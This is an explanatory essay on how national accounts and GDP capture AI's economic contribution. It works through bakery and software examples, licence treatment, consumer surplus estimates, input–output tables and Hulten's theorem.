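# Measuring the Economic Footprint of AI When It Is an Input to Everything

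## What GDP counts, and four meanings of AI's footprint

The economic footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) is its effect on what a country produces, spends and earns. Governments track all three through the national accounts, a bookkeeping system for the whole economy whose best-known total is gross domestic product (GDP). AI is hard to see in these accounts because businesses buy much of it to help them make something else, such as an insurance policy or a piece of software, and the published figures show the policy or the software. Highfill and Samuels work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP. They begin *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) by conceding that the US accounts have no line item for AI's economic impact.

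The missing line follows from a few accounting rules, and the rules are easier to see with bread.

### One loaf, three sums

In a hypothetical economy with two firms, a mill grows its own wheat and sells $40 of flour to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread to households. The economy's gross output is the two firms' total sales, $140. This overstates what the economy made because it counts the flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. The flour is an intermediate input, a good or service that a producer buys and uses up in making something else within the accounting period.

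Statisticians can avoid double counting in three ways. Under the production approach, they add up each firm's value added, which is its gross output minus its intermediate inputs. The mill adds $40 and the bakery $60, so GDP is $100. Under the expenditure approach, they add up spending on household and government consumption, investment and exports, then subtract imports. Only the bread goes to a final user, and it costs $100. Under the income approach, they add up what people and firms earn. Suppose the mill pays $30 in wages and keeps $10, while the bakery pays $45 and keeps $15. Total wages of $75 plus the firms' surplus of $25 again give a GDP of $100.

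The three sums agree because every dollar a household pays for bread becomes someone's wage or profit, at the bakery or the mill. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the same three formulas for the US accounts. Its income formula also includes two items that the bakery example omits, taxes on production and imports (less subsidies) and an allowance for wear on equipment.

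Two variations matter for AI. If the bakery imports its flour, households still spend $100, but statisticians subtract the $40 of imports, so GDP is only $60. If the bakery instead uses local flour and also buys a $10 oven from a local workshop that buys no inputs, GDP rises to $110. The oven will last for years, so accountants treat it as investment, which is a final use, even though a business bought it to make bread. If the bakery instead pays the workshop $10 to hire an oven built some years ago, the hire charge is an intermediate input, like flour. GDP stays at $100, but $10 of it is now the workshop's value added, and the bakery's value added falls to $50. GDP is $10 higher when the bakery buys the oven than when it hires one, even though it makes the same bread in both cases.

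### Supply and use tables, and the missing row

National accountants keep the three sums consistent through supply and use tables. A supply table shows which industries make each product. In the two-firm economy without the oven, its two entries are $40 of flour from milling and $100 of bread from baking. A use table shows who buys each product and, below that, what each industry pays out in wages and keeps as surplus.

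| | Milling | Baking | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 30 | 45 | | 75 |
| Surplus | 10 | 15 | | 25 |
| Value added | 40 | 60 | | 100 |
| Gross output | 40 | 100 | | 140 |

The flour row lists the buyers of flour, and the baking column lists the bakery's costs and surplus, which add up to its $100 of sales. An economist can therefore look up how much flour the baking industry buys, but nobody can do the same for AI.

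American supply and use tables have thousands of product categories, including separate ones for three types of powered circular saw blade, but none for AI alone (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*). AI chips are grouped with other chips, AI software with other software, and AI research with other research. Version 2.1 of the international Central Product Classification, on which many countries base their own classifications, does not mention AI at all, according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*.

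GDP statistics have no separate category for AI either. According to Georgetown University Library, AI has no code of its own in the North American Industry Classification System, which the United States, Canada and Mexico share. Britain's Standard Industrial Classification also lacks an AI code, which is why the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes experimental methods for finding AI firms. Analysts looking for AI's contribution to British growth therefore have to use broader industry groups. Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) cites as evidence rapid growth in "computer programming, consultancy and related activities", a group that includes much besides AI.

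Industry classifications change slowly. Officials revise the North American one every five years, and the Census Bureau, which runs the main US business surveys, plans to have most of its programmes on the 2022 version by the end of 2027, when the next revision is due. The international standard for national accounts is also changing. The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, which Britain still follows, does not mention AI, but the 2025 edition classes it as a distinct type of software (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025, *Making AI Count*).

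A new row would still miss much AI, because sellers build it into other products. In the working group's example, when a farmer buys an autonomous tractor, the accounts record only a tractor. Coyle and Poquiz describe the same problem with office software that has gained AI features, and add that existing surveys tend to group purchases of AI services with those of other software services.

### Four questions

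Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by AI's footprint. They may want to know how much AI the economy produces, how widely firms and households use it, how it affects output and productivity, or how far the economy depends on it. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, lists production, use and impact as aspects that statistical agencies are grappling with, but does not list dependence.

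Production is the closest of the four to ordinary GDP accounting. It is measured by value added, which can be much smaller than sales. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) counted more than 5,800 AI companies with revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion, so the sector looks about twice as large when measured by revenue. Adding up the revenues of chip makers, cloud firms and model developers also counts some output more than once, since these companies sell to one another. Production is counted in the country where it takes place, so a country whose firms rent all their AI from abroad produces none of it, however much they use.

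Surveys measure the use, or diffusion, of AI. The ONS (the UK's Office for National Statistics) found that the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that report using AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35%, with 58% in information and communication and 13% in construction. In the United States, just over 21% of businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a BEA working paper cited by TechInformed. The two figures are not directly comparable because the UK one leaves out the smallest firms, which adopt AI less often. Both also count a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. The ONS found some sign that use is shallow, as the average adopter went from about 1.4 kinds of AI technology to about 1.6 over the same period.

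Production and use can move in opposite directions. If the price of an AI service falls by 90% and customers use five times as much of it, the seller's revenue halves.

AI's footprint can also mean its effect on the output of the organizations that use it. Suppose a new kind of flour lets the bakery make 10% more bread with the same staff and the same spending on flour. Economists count the gain as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. The mill's sales do not change, so a statistician who studied only the mill would miss the gain. Likewise, any effect of AI would be in the output of hospitals, banks and software companies, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened to them.

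Even there, input–output tables may show little of what changed. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of steam engines. Had the tables existed during the industrial revolution, economists would have seen more engines going into the textile industry and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. They would have needed counts of factories and urban textile workers to see that. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, and they expect larger effects later.

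The last meaning is dependence, the loss of output that would follow if AI, or one supplier of it, became scarce. This loss can be much larger than spending suggests, and electricity is the standard example. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and the whole US electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP. An industry's sales divided by GDP is its Domar weight. By Hulten's theorem, if an industry in an efficient economy becomes 1% less productive, GDP falls by 1% times the industry's Domar weight. That is about 0.04% of GDP for both Walmart and electricity.

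The answer is about right for a setback of 1% but badly wrong for a large one, because the theorem holds exactly only for very small changes. If Walmart closed, its customers would shop elsewhere, but if the power stations closed, the bakery, the trains and most of the hospital would stop. Spending on electricity is low because electricity is plentiful and therefore cheap. Its price reflects what one more unit is worth to a buyer who already has enough, and is almost no guide to the value of the units that buyer could not do without. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that after a series of supply cuts, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. The world already depended on oil in 1972, but the 2% share barely reflected it.

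Spending on AI could be small because few activities need it, or because activities that depend heavily on it can buy it cheaply. AI's share of GDP is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how easily users could go back to working without it.

### Who measures, and who needs the answers

In the United States, BEA compiles GDP and the supply and use tables. Arora promised that BEA would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during 2026. The Census Bureau surveys firms about what they do. Its Annual Business Survey, run with the National Science Foundation's statistics centre, goes to around 230,000 employers a year and has included questions on AI since the 2019 edition. A second Census Bureau survey, begun in 2022, covers the previous two weeks, so its figures are much more recent. In Britain the ONS does both jobs. Its *Measuring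 artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, is a plan for a supplementary account that would regroup AI-related activity already inside GDP. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, works on methods that several governments can share. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, estimates AI investment in European Union countries by applying AI shares to published national accounts.

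Central banks are among the institutions most interested in these measurements. Carollo and colleagues, staff at the US Federal Reserve, find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, that software prices have also risen, and that together these increases have raised headline inflation. A lasting rise in productivity would push inflation down, so central banks need to know both how fast the AI industry is growing and how much its customers gain from it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve note, lists public indicators for this purpose, and the Bank of Canada published Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) as staff research. Finance ministries care most about the effect on productivity, because they forecast tax receipts from the growth of output. Regulators are more often concerned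 with dependence. Coyle and Poquiz identify the exposure of national AI systems to foreign suppliers as a policy problem, especially for governments that regard AI as critical infrastructure, and consider current trade statistics too coarse to measure that exposure.

### The computer precedent

Economists had similar trouble measuring the effect of computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels estimate that it took about 13 years for a consensus to form that this was no longer true. By then researchers agreed that the production of information technology was the dominant source of total factor productivity growth from the mid-1990s into the early 2000s. Producing and investing in the technology accounted for over a quarter of US economic growth in those years, but researchers found little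 evidence of wider spillovers to the firms that used it.

Better bookkeeping helped settle the argument. In 1996 BEA adopted chain-type indexes, which update the weights on different products as the economy shifts between them. The older method held the weights fixed, which distorted the measurements as computers got cheaper and more numerous every year. In 1999 BEA began to count business software as investment. In the bakery example, software had been counted like flour and was now counted like an oven, so GDP rose even though programmers were doing the same work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles US price and productivity data, extended its use of hedonic prices, which adjust for quality so that a faster computer at an unchanged price counts as a cheaper one.

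The rest came with time, as more years of data accumulated and the production and use of computers actually sped up in the 1990s. The precedent therefore doesn't prove that AI's effect already exists and is merely unrecorded. Messer (2026) argues in the commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that companies are to blame because they use AI to cut costs when they should be building with it. Coyle and Poquiz put more weight on the statistics, which they say show a transformation only after long lags, once classifications, data collection and even concepts have caught up. Both explanations could be right, as both were for computers.

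AI is in one respect harder to track than computers were. Firms that adopted computers in the 1990s had to buy machines, and the accounts recorded those purchases as investment by the firms' industries. Highfill and Samuels observe that firms adopting AI do not necessarily need to make large capital investments of that kind. Many pay a monthly fee for access instead.

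## How GDP records AI bought by businesses

GDP records AI differently depending on whether a company pays for it by the month, buys a program that contains it, or has its own staff build such a program. Highfill and colleagues (2025) work through the three cases using small hypothetical amounts.

### Buying AI, building it and working with it

In the simplest case, a telecommunications company pays a software design firm $100 for a customer-service application that uses AI. The design firm spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, so its value added is $80. Its suppliers add the other $20, so GDP rises by $100. National accountants record the purchase as investment in software, as they would a payroll program.

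Suppose the telecommunications company instead builds the application itself, with staff it already employs. It spends $50 on research to develop the AI and $50 on programming to turn it into working software. GDP again rises by $100, because accountants treat the research and the software as own-account investment, meaning assets a firm makes for its own use. They usually value such assets at what they cost to make.

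On the income side, the whole $100 appears as the company's surplus, even though wages are most of what the project cost. Those wages were already in the accounts as a cost of running a phone company, so when accountants add a $100 asset to the company's output, the wage bill stays the same and the surplus goes up by $100.

In the last case, a design firm uses AI as a tool. It pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, writes a custom program with it, and sells the program to a client for $100.

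| | AI provider | Design firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Bought from other firms | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Value added | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| of which wages | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| of which surplus | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The two firms' revenues sum to $125, but GDP is $100 because the client's program is the only final purchase. The code generator is an intermediate input, like the bakery's flour. Highfill and colleagues point out that attributing $25 of the $100 program to AI leaves out any time the tool saved the design firm. That gain should be part of the firm's $20 surplus, but nobody can separate it from the rest.

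### One payment of $25, three levels of GDP

The code generator counts as an intermediate input only because the licence is short. If the design firm had paid the same $25 for a three-year licence, accountants would have counted it as investment. The program and the licence would then both be final purchases, and GDP would be $125. The design firm would have no intermediate inputs to subtract, so its value added would rise from $75 to $100 and its surplus from $20 to $45.

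GDP also depends on where the provider is located. If the design firm buys the three-month licence from a foreign company, the client still spends $100, but statisticians subtract $25 of imports, so GDP is $75. The other $25 counts toward the GDP of the provider's country. A long licence from a foreign provider adds $25 of investment and subtracts $25 of imports, so GDP is $100.

| | Domestic provider | Foreign provider |
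|---|---|---|
| Short licence (intermediate input) | 100 | 75 |
| Long licence (investment) | 125 | 100 |

In all four cases the same programmers use the same tool to write the same program.

*Digitalisation*, a draft chapter on digital products for the 2025 System of National Accounts, hosted by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), treats a software licence that runs for more than a year as an asset of the firm that holds it, and a shorter one as an intermediate input. For practical reasons, a one-year licence that renews automatically also counts as an asset. Cloud computing, in which customers pay for their use of a remote data centre's machines over a network, is mostly an intermediate input. Two companies could therefore use the same AI model for the same work, one under an automatically renewing annual licence and the other on a pay-as-you-go account, and only the first company's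 spending would count as investment.

Unlike GDP, net domestic product deducts the wearing out of assets, so part of the difference disappears from it over time. If the design firm's long licence lasts two years and accountants write off $12.50 in each, net domestic product is $112.50 in the first year and $12.50 below GDP in the second. Over the two years the accountants add $25 and deduct $25, so total net product is the same as if they had treated the licence as an intermediate input. Few people quote net domestic product, though, and the quarterly growth figures in the news are for GDP.

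Renting also changes who appears to be investing. When a bank stops buying servers and software and pays a cloud company instead, the bank's investment falls and the cloud company's rises as it equips its data centres. The IMF draft warns that this shift makes it harder to analyse how much information technology contributes to growth. It also encourages countries to report AI separately within software assets, but that figure would leave out firms that only rent AI.

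The type of buyer also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists sales of AI and computing that enter US GDP directly as final use: a household subscribes to ChatGPT (consumption), the Department of Defense runs its models on a commercial cloud (government spending), a foreign firm uses a data centre in the United States (exports), or an AI laboratory rents computing to train a new model, which counts as research and therefore as investment. When a car maker uses the same data centre to help run its production line, or a company buys ChatGPT for its employees, the purchase is an intermediate input.

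Carpinelli and colleagues forecast that the yearly revenue of new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the spending to build them. They base this on a calculation that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. The forecast assumes that most of the computing goes to final users. When a bank rents a rack, the cloud company's value added goes up and the bank's goes down, so GDP rises only if the bank produces more or saves on something else it buys from other companies. They know of no data on how AI sales divide between final and intermediate use, but in January 2026 they thought the assumption reasonable because few firms outside the AI industry had adopted AI. That assumption will become less safe if adoption keeps spreading.

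### Why AI revenues do not add up to a share of GDP

News reports often add up the sales of AI companies and compare the total with the size of the economy. To see the problem with this comparison, suppose a data-centre owner rents chips to a model provider for $40. The provider sells an application company access to its model for $60, and the application company sells a finished product to a household for $80.

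| | Sales | Bought from the previous firm | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Model provider | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Application company | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 100 | 80 |

Total revenue is $180, but GDP is $80, the amount the household spent. Total revenue includes the chip rental three times, once in each firm's price, and the model provider's own contribution twice.

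The $180 in total AI revenue depends on how many companies are involved in making the product. If one company owned the chips, the model and the application, the total would be $80 and the household would get the same product. In practice, Google has its own data centres, models and applications, while Anthropic, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's payments count as Amazon's revenue, and Anthropic has to recover them from its own customers. If Amazon bought Anthropic, the two companies' combined revenue would fall without any change in what customers received.

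Headline totals also mix in sales that are not AI and production that took place elsewhere. The three largest cloud companies took in around $350 billion over the four quarters to late 2025, by Carpinelli and colleagues' count. The companies do not publish how much of this came from AI, and the economists think that conventional services such as web hosting probably still make up the majority of cloud revenue. The same companies run data centres around the world, so part of the revenue may belong in other countries' GDP. Dividing $350 billion by American GDP gives a percentage, but it isn't AI's share of American output. (Gross sales are the right number for an industry's Domar weight, which serves a different purpose.)

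The value added by AI firms can differ from final spending on AI. If the application company sells its $80 product to an insurer instead of a household, the three firms' value added is still $80, but no final user buys any AI. The $80 is part of the price of insurance policies.

### AI without a price of its own

The firms in the examples so far all billed someone for AI, but much AI reaches its users without a separate bill. Suppose an office software package costs $20 a month per employee and its publisher adds an AI writing assistant. If the price stays at $20, spending on the package doesn't change. If the publisher raises the price to $23, accountants record $3 more spending on software, which could be a charge for the assistant or an ordinary price rise.

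The publisher may rent the assistant's model from an AI company, in which case the payment is an intermediate input of the publisher. If the publisher built the model itself, there is no sale, and the model appears in GDP only as own-account investment.

A bank whose chatbot answers questions about lost cards does not charge for the answers. It recovers the cost through fees and the gap between the interest it charges and the interest it pays. The cost of AI in search results reaches households less directly. The search company earns its money from advertisers, such as a maker of running shoes, and the shoe maker recovers its advertising costs in the price of the shoes. A household that buys the shoes pays for a small part of the AI, whether or not it uses the search engine, but the national accounts record only a purchase of shoes.

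Coyle and Poquiz name search engines, the programming site GitHub, Microsoft 365 and Adobe Acrobat among the products that now contain AI in this way. Statisticians could treat the added AI as an improvement in quality and adjust their price indexes, so that the same $20 would count as more software. That would make the figure for real output more accurate, but it would not show which industries were using the AI.

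Bundling can also put a product in the wrong category. Under the IMF draft's rules, a company's total output is correct even if it gives away one item in a bundle, because the price of the other items covers it. But if the customer gets free software that it will use for years and pays for a support contract that it uses up in a year, accountants will record only an intermediate input and leave the software out of investment.

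### Free chatbots and consumer surplus

National accountants value what a business sells at its price, so they value a free chatbot at zero. The cost of running it still enters GDP if paying customers cover it. According to Coyle and Poquiz, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so roughly 4% of users paid. Household consumption includes what those subscribers spent, part of which covered the cost of serving the other 96%, but nothing for the free service itself.

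The IMF draft concludes that free products do not make a company's measured total output too low, since its revenue must at least cover its operating costs. But a company funded by investors can spend more on operations than it earns. Suppose a chatbot company pays $50 in wages and $50 for computing and earns $80 from subscriptions. Its value added is $30, its surplus is minus $20, and final spending is $80 for a service that cost $100 to provide. GDP then leaves out part of the cost of the free service and all of its value to users beyond that cost.

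Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays for it consumer surplus. For generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it with a survey of American adults who use the tools. They asked each person whether he or she would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which they picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers show how the share of people who accept rises with the offer, p. The economists fitted a curve to them in which the odds of accepting depend on the logarithm of p:

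Probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β ln p)))

The median valuation is the offer that half would accept, exp(−α/β). The mean is the area between $0 and $500 under the curve showing the share who would refuse each offer. In March 2026 the median was about $11 a month and the mean $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 12 months and about 115 million users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average valuation has fallen slightly since March, so all of the increase since then came from new users.

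The gap between $11 and $124.50 shows that a minority of users account for most of the total. Of those surveyed in March, 12% refused even $500. Each of them counts as $500 in the mean, so together they contribute about $60 of the $124.50, and the true figure for them could be much higher. It could also be lower, because the offers were hypothetical and people gave up no real money by refusing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They expect the bias from hypothetical answers to be similar in each survey, which would make the growth more reliable than the level. They also suspect that people answering the survey forget about AI inside other products, such as search results.

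The economists compare the $172 billion with global consumer revenue of $14.2 billion from such tools in 2025 and conclude that users receive most of the benefit. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner made in July 2025, but the conclusion would hold even if actual revenue were several times higher.

It would still be a mistake to add $183 billion to GDP. GDP values everything at its price, so it also leaves out the consumer surplus from coffee, tap water and electricity, and adding the surplus for AI alone would overstate AI's size relative to everything else. It could also count some benefits twice. Almost half of the people in the March survey used the tools for work, and their valuations were higher on average. If an employee would refuse to give up a chatbot because it helps her write reports, some of its value is already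 in her employer's output or her pay.

### When AI replaces a purchase

AI can also remove spending from GDP. Suppose a household used to pay an accountant $200 to prepare its tax return and now does the job itself with a $20 chatbot subscription. The return is just as good, but the household now does most of the work, and GDP does not include unpaid work at home. Unless the household spends the $180 it saves on something else, GDP falls by that amount while the household is no worse off. Coyle and Poquiz call this "output-saving" technical change, a term from Hulten and Nakamura, and give medical triage by chatbot and faster legal services as examples. They expect total output to recover eventually as people and money move to other uses, but think measured output and welfare could diverge in the meantime.

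The effect of a business's AI use on GDP depends on what the business stops buying. If a publisher stops paying an agency $30 for a translation and has its existing staff do the work with AI, its intermediate inputs fall by $30 and its value added rises by $30. The agency loses the same amount, so GDP does not change at first. Custom software is different because accountants count it as investment. If a company used to pay $100 for a program and an employee now makes an equally good one with AI in a day, accountants record the program as own-account investment and value it at cost, perhaps $10. Investment and GDP are then $90 lower, although the company has the same program. A good price index for software could correct this in real terms, but without one, real investment also appears to fall.

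Similar problems arise when a company replaces a commissioned advertising film with a generated one, or paid software with a free program. Coyle and Poquiz doubt that either of the usual valuation methods works for AI-generated songs and films. The cost of making them is close to zero, and a market price for a comparable work is hard to find because it is unclear what counts as comparable.

### Where the buyer's gain goes

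Suppose that without the code generator, the design firm would have paid $85 in wages to write the $100 program and kept $15. With the tool, it pays $55 in wages and $25 for the licence, so each program costs $5 less to make. The firm can keep the $5, give it to its staff, or cut its price.

| | Without AI | Keeps the gain | Raises pay | Cuts the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
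| AI licence | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wages | 85 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Surplus | 15 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The AI provider is paid $25 in every case with AI, so a researcher who looked only at AI sales could not tell the three cases apart, or distinguish them from a case in which the tool saved nothing. The researcher could not identify the gain from the design firm's own figures either, because surplus is whatever remains after costs, and a cheaper office lease could also raise it by $5. If the firm cuts its price, GDP in current money is $5 lower than before the firm adopted the tool, and the gain appears only if statisticians notice that the same program now costs less.

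The larger gain in this example is the $30 of programmers' time that the firm saves on each program. If those programmers do other work, at this firm or elsewhere, GDP grows, and the growth appears as more software or more of whatever else they produce. If they stay unemployed, GDP doesn't grow.

The AI provider could also take the gain for itself by raising the licence fee from $25 to $30. Only then would the buyer's saving appear in an AI company's revenue. Sellers of new technology seem to have rarely managed this on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the total benefit from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

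Savings on materials are just as hard to trace. Qantas, one of Coyle and Poquiz's examples, uses AI to plan flight routes and burns less fuel as a result. Fuel is an intermediate input, so using less of it raises the airline's value added, just as a fall in fuel prices would.

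## Tracing AI through input–output tables

A bank that subscribes to accounting software may be paying for AI without knowing it, because the software firm may rent an AI model and include the cost in its price. Economists trace such chains of payments with input–output analysis, which Wassily Leontief first applied to American data in the 1930s and 1940s, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) recounts. They can use it to calculate how much of one industry's output goes into any final product, both directly and through chains of suppliers.

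Real tables have no AI row, so the method is easiest to follow in an invented economy whose tables do have one.

### An economy of 1,000

Suppose GDP is 1,000 and there are three industries: AI, software, and everything else ("the rest"). Each row of the input–output table lists an industry's sales by buyer.

| Seller | To AI | To software | To the rest | To final users | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
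| AI | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Software | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The rest | 4 | 20 | 0 | 955 | 979 |
| Value added | 16 | 70 | 914 | | 1,000 |

AI's share of this economy is 0.5%, 1.6% or 2%, depending on the measure. Households buy 5 of AI as a final product, which is 0.5% of GDP. AI firms sell 20 and buy 4 from the rest of the economy, so their value added is 16, or 1.6% of GDP. Their gross sales of 20 are 2% of GDP, which is the industry's Domar weight. All three figures are correct, but a reader who isn't told which measure is being quoted could misjudge AI's share by a factor of four.

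We can trace the AI further by dividing each industry's purchases by its gross output. Software buys 10 of AI to produce 100, so its AI coefficient is 0.10. The rest buys 5 of AI to produce 979, so its coefficient is 0.0051. All the coefficients form a matrix, A, in which the entry in row i and column j is the amount of product i that industry j buys per dollar of its own output.

| | AI | Software | The rest |
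|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0051 |
| Software | 0 | 0 | 0.0613 |
| The rest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If x is the list of gross outputs and f the list of final sales, every industry's output goes either to other producers or to final users:

x = Ax + f

Solving for x gives x = (I − A)^−1 f, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix (I − A)^−1 is the Leontief inverse. It adds up the direct and indirect purchases behind a dollar of final sales. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a paper on the rise of services, writes it as a sum of rounds:

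(I − A)^−1 = I + A + A² + A³ + …

When a household spends one dollar on the rest of the economy, say on a haircut, the rest buys 0.51 cents of AI and 6.13 cents of software in the first round. In the second, the software industry buys AI worth 10% of that software, or 0.61 cents. Software and AI firms also buy from the rest, which needs a little more AI and software to supply them, but all the later rounds together add less than 0.02 cents. The dollar therefore embodies about 1.14 cents of AI. A survey of hairdressers' AI spending would count only the 0.51 cents they spend directly.

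The same calculation for each product, multiplied by its final sales, accounts for all 20 of AI's output.

| Final product | Final sales | AI per dollar | AI embodied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 | 1.0023 | 5.0 |
| Software | 40 | 0.1025 | 4.1 |
| The rest | 955 | 0.0114 | 10.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 20.0 |

Software firms buy twice as much AI as the rest of the economy combined. But they sell 60% of their output to other industries, and the AI used to make that output becomes an indirect input to what those industries produce. As a result, more than half of all AI ends up in the products of industries other than software.

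BEA publishes A as a "direct requirements" table and the inverse as "total requirements" tables. Until April 2009, it called the inverse's entries "multipliers." According to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. I-O Accounts* (2006), it dropped the word to clarify that the entries refer to gross output and differ from the multipliers economists use to judge the effect of government spending on GDP. The dollar spent on the haircut requires about $1.09 of gross output in the three industries but generates exactly $1 of value added, of which AI firms earn 0.91 cents.

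The matrix A covers only intermediate inputs, a gap that matters a good deal for AI. If the rest of the economy bought its 60 of software on three-year licences, accountants would count the 60 as investment, which is part of final sales, and the Leontief inverse would no longer connect that software, or the AI inside it, to haircuts.

### Hulten's theorem

The Leontief inverse shows where AI goes. For the effect of better AI on total output, economists usually turn to Hulten's theorem. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved it using the weights that Evsey Domar had proposed in 1961. It gives the growth of total factor productivity in the whole economy as a weighted sum:

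aggregate productivity growth = sum over industries of (sales ÷ GDP) × industry productivity growth

Suppose the AI industry becomes 10% more productive, so that it makes 22 units instead of 20 with the same staff, chips and electricity. At the existing price the two extra units are worth 2, which is 0.2% of 1,000. The theorem gives the same answer, because 10% times the Domar weight of 2% is 0.2%.

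Software firms may respond by using more AI and fewer programmers, and the programmers will move to other work. Hulten's result requires no data on such shifts because he assumes competitive equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a dollar's worth of labour already produces a dollar's worth of output wherever it is used, so moving a little of it elsewhere gains nothing. He also assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling all of an industry's inputs doubles its output, and a fixed total supply of labour and capital.

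The 0.2% can also be split by product using the Leontief inverse. If competition passes the whole gain on to buyers, the price of AI falls by about 10%, the price of software by about 1% and the price of everything else by 0.11%. Weighted by final sales, these price cuts are worth 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.11% of GDP, which add up to 0.2%. More than half of the benefit thus reaches households as a price cut of about 0.1% on things such as haircuts, groceries and rent, which is too small for households to notice or for price collectors to trace to AI.

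The Domar weights in this economy are 2%, 10% and 97.9%, which sum to 109.9%. They can correctly sum to more than 100% because, as Hulten explains, an improvement in an industry that supplies others also expands its customers' inputs. The weights have to count this effect, whereas value added is designed to avoid counting inputs twice. In the bakery economy, flour is 40% of the value of bread, so the mill's weight is 40% and the bakery's is 100%. If the mill becomes 1% more productive, it makes 1% more flour, enough for about 0.4% more bread. If the bakery also becomes 1% more productive, it makes another 1% more bread from the same ingredients. Output rises by about 1.4% in total, although neither firm improved by more than 1%.

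The theorem is only a first-order approximation, which is why it gives a poor estimate of the effect of losing electricity. Baqaee and Farhi note that it is exact in a Cobb–Douglas economy, where every buyer spends a fixed share of its budget on each input regardless of price.

AI's Domar weight of 2% applies to improvements in making AI, such as running a model on fewer chips, so it doesn't limit what AI can do for the economy. If software firms become 10% more productive because they have learned to use AI well, the relevant weight is software's, and GDP rises by 1%. A 1% productivity gain in the rest of the economy would add nearly as much. How much of the improvement in AI is attributed to AI firms also depends on price statistics. If statisticians treat a better model at an unchanged fee as more AI, they attribute the improvement to the AI industry. Otherwise, it appears as productivity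 growth among the industry's customers.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known use of the theorem for AI applies it to tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer, rather than to the AI industry. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) in effect treats each task as a tiny producer weighted by its share of GDP. The productivity gain is then the share of GDP in tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. He concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

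Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the formula into four inputs and substitute their own values. The table gives Acemoglu's inputs as they report them, their preferred inputs, and the range they consider defensible.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those where AI will pay | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
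| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

In the economy of 1,000, Acemoglu's numbers imply that firms will use AI for work worth about 46 and do it about 15% more cheaply, which saves 7. Aghion and Bunel's numbers imply work worth 300 and a saving of 68, or 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year. The savings differ almost tenfold, although no single number differs by much more than a factor of three, because each saving is the product of four uncertain numbers. The theorem does not help in choosing between them.

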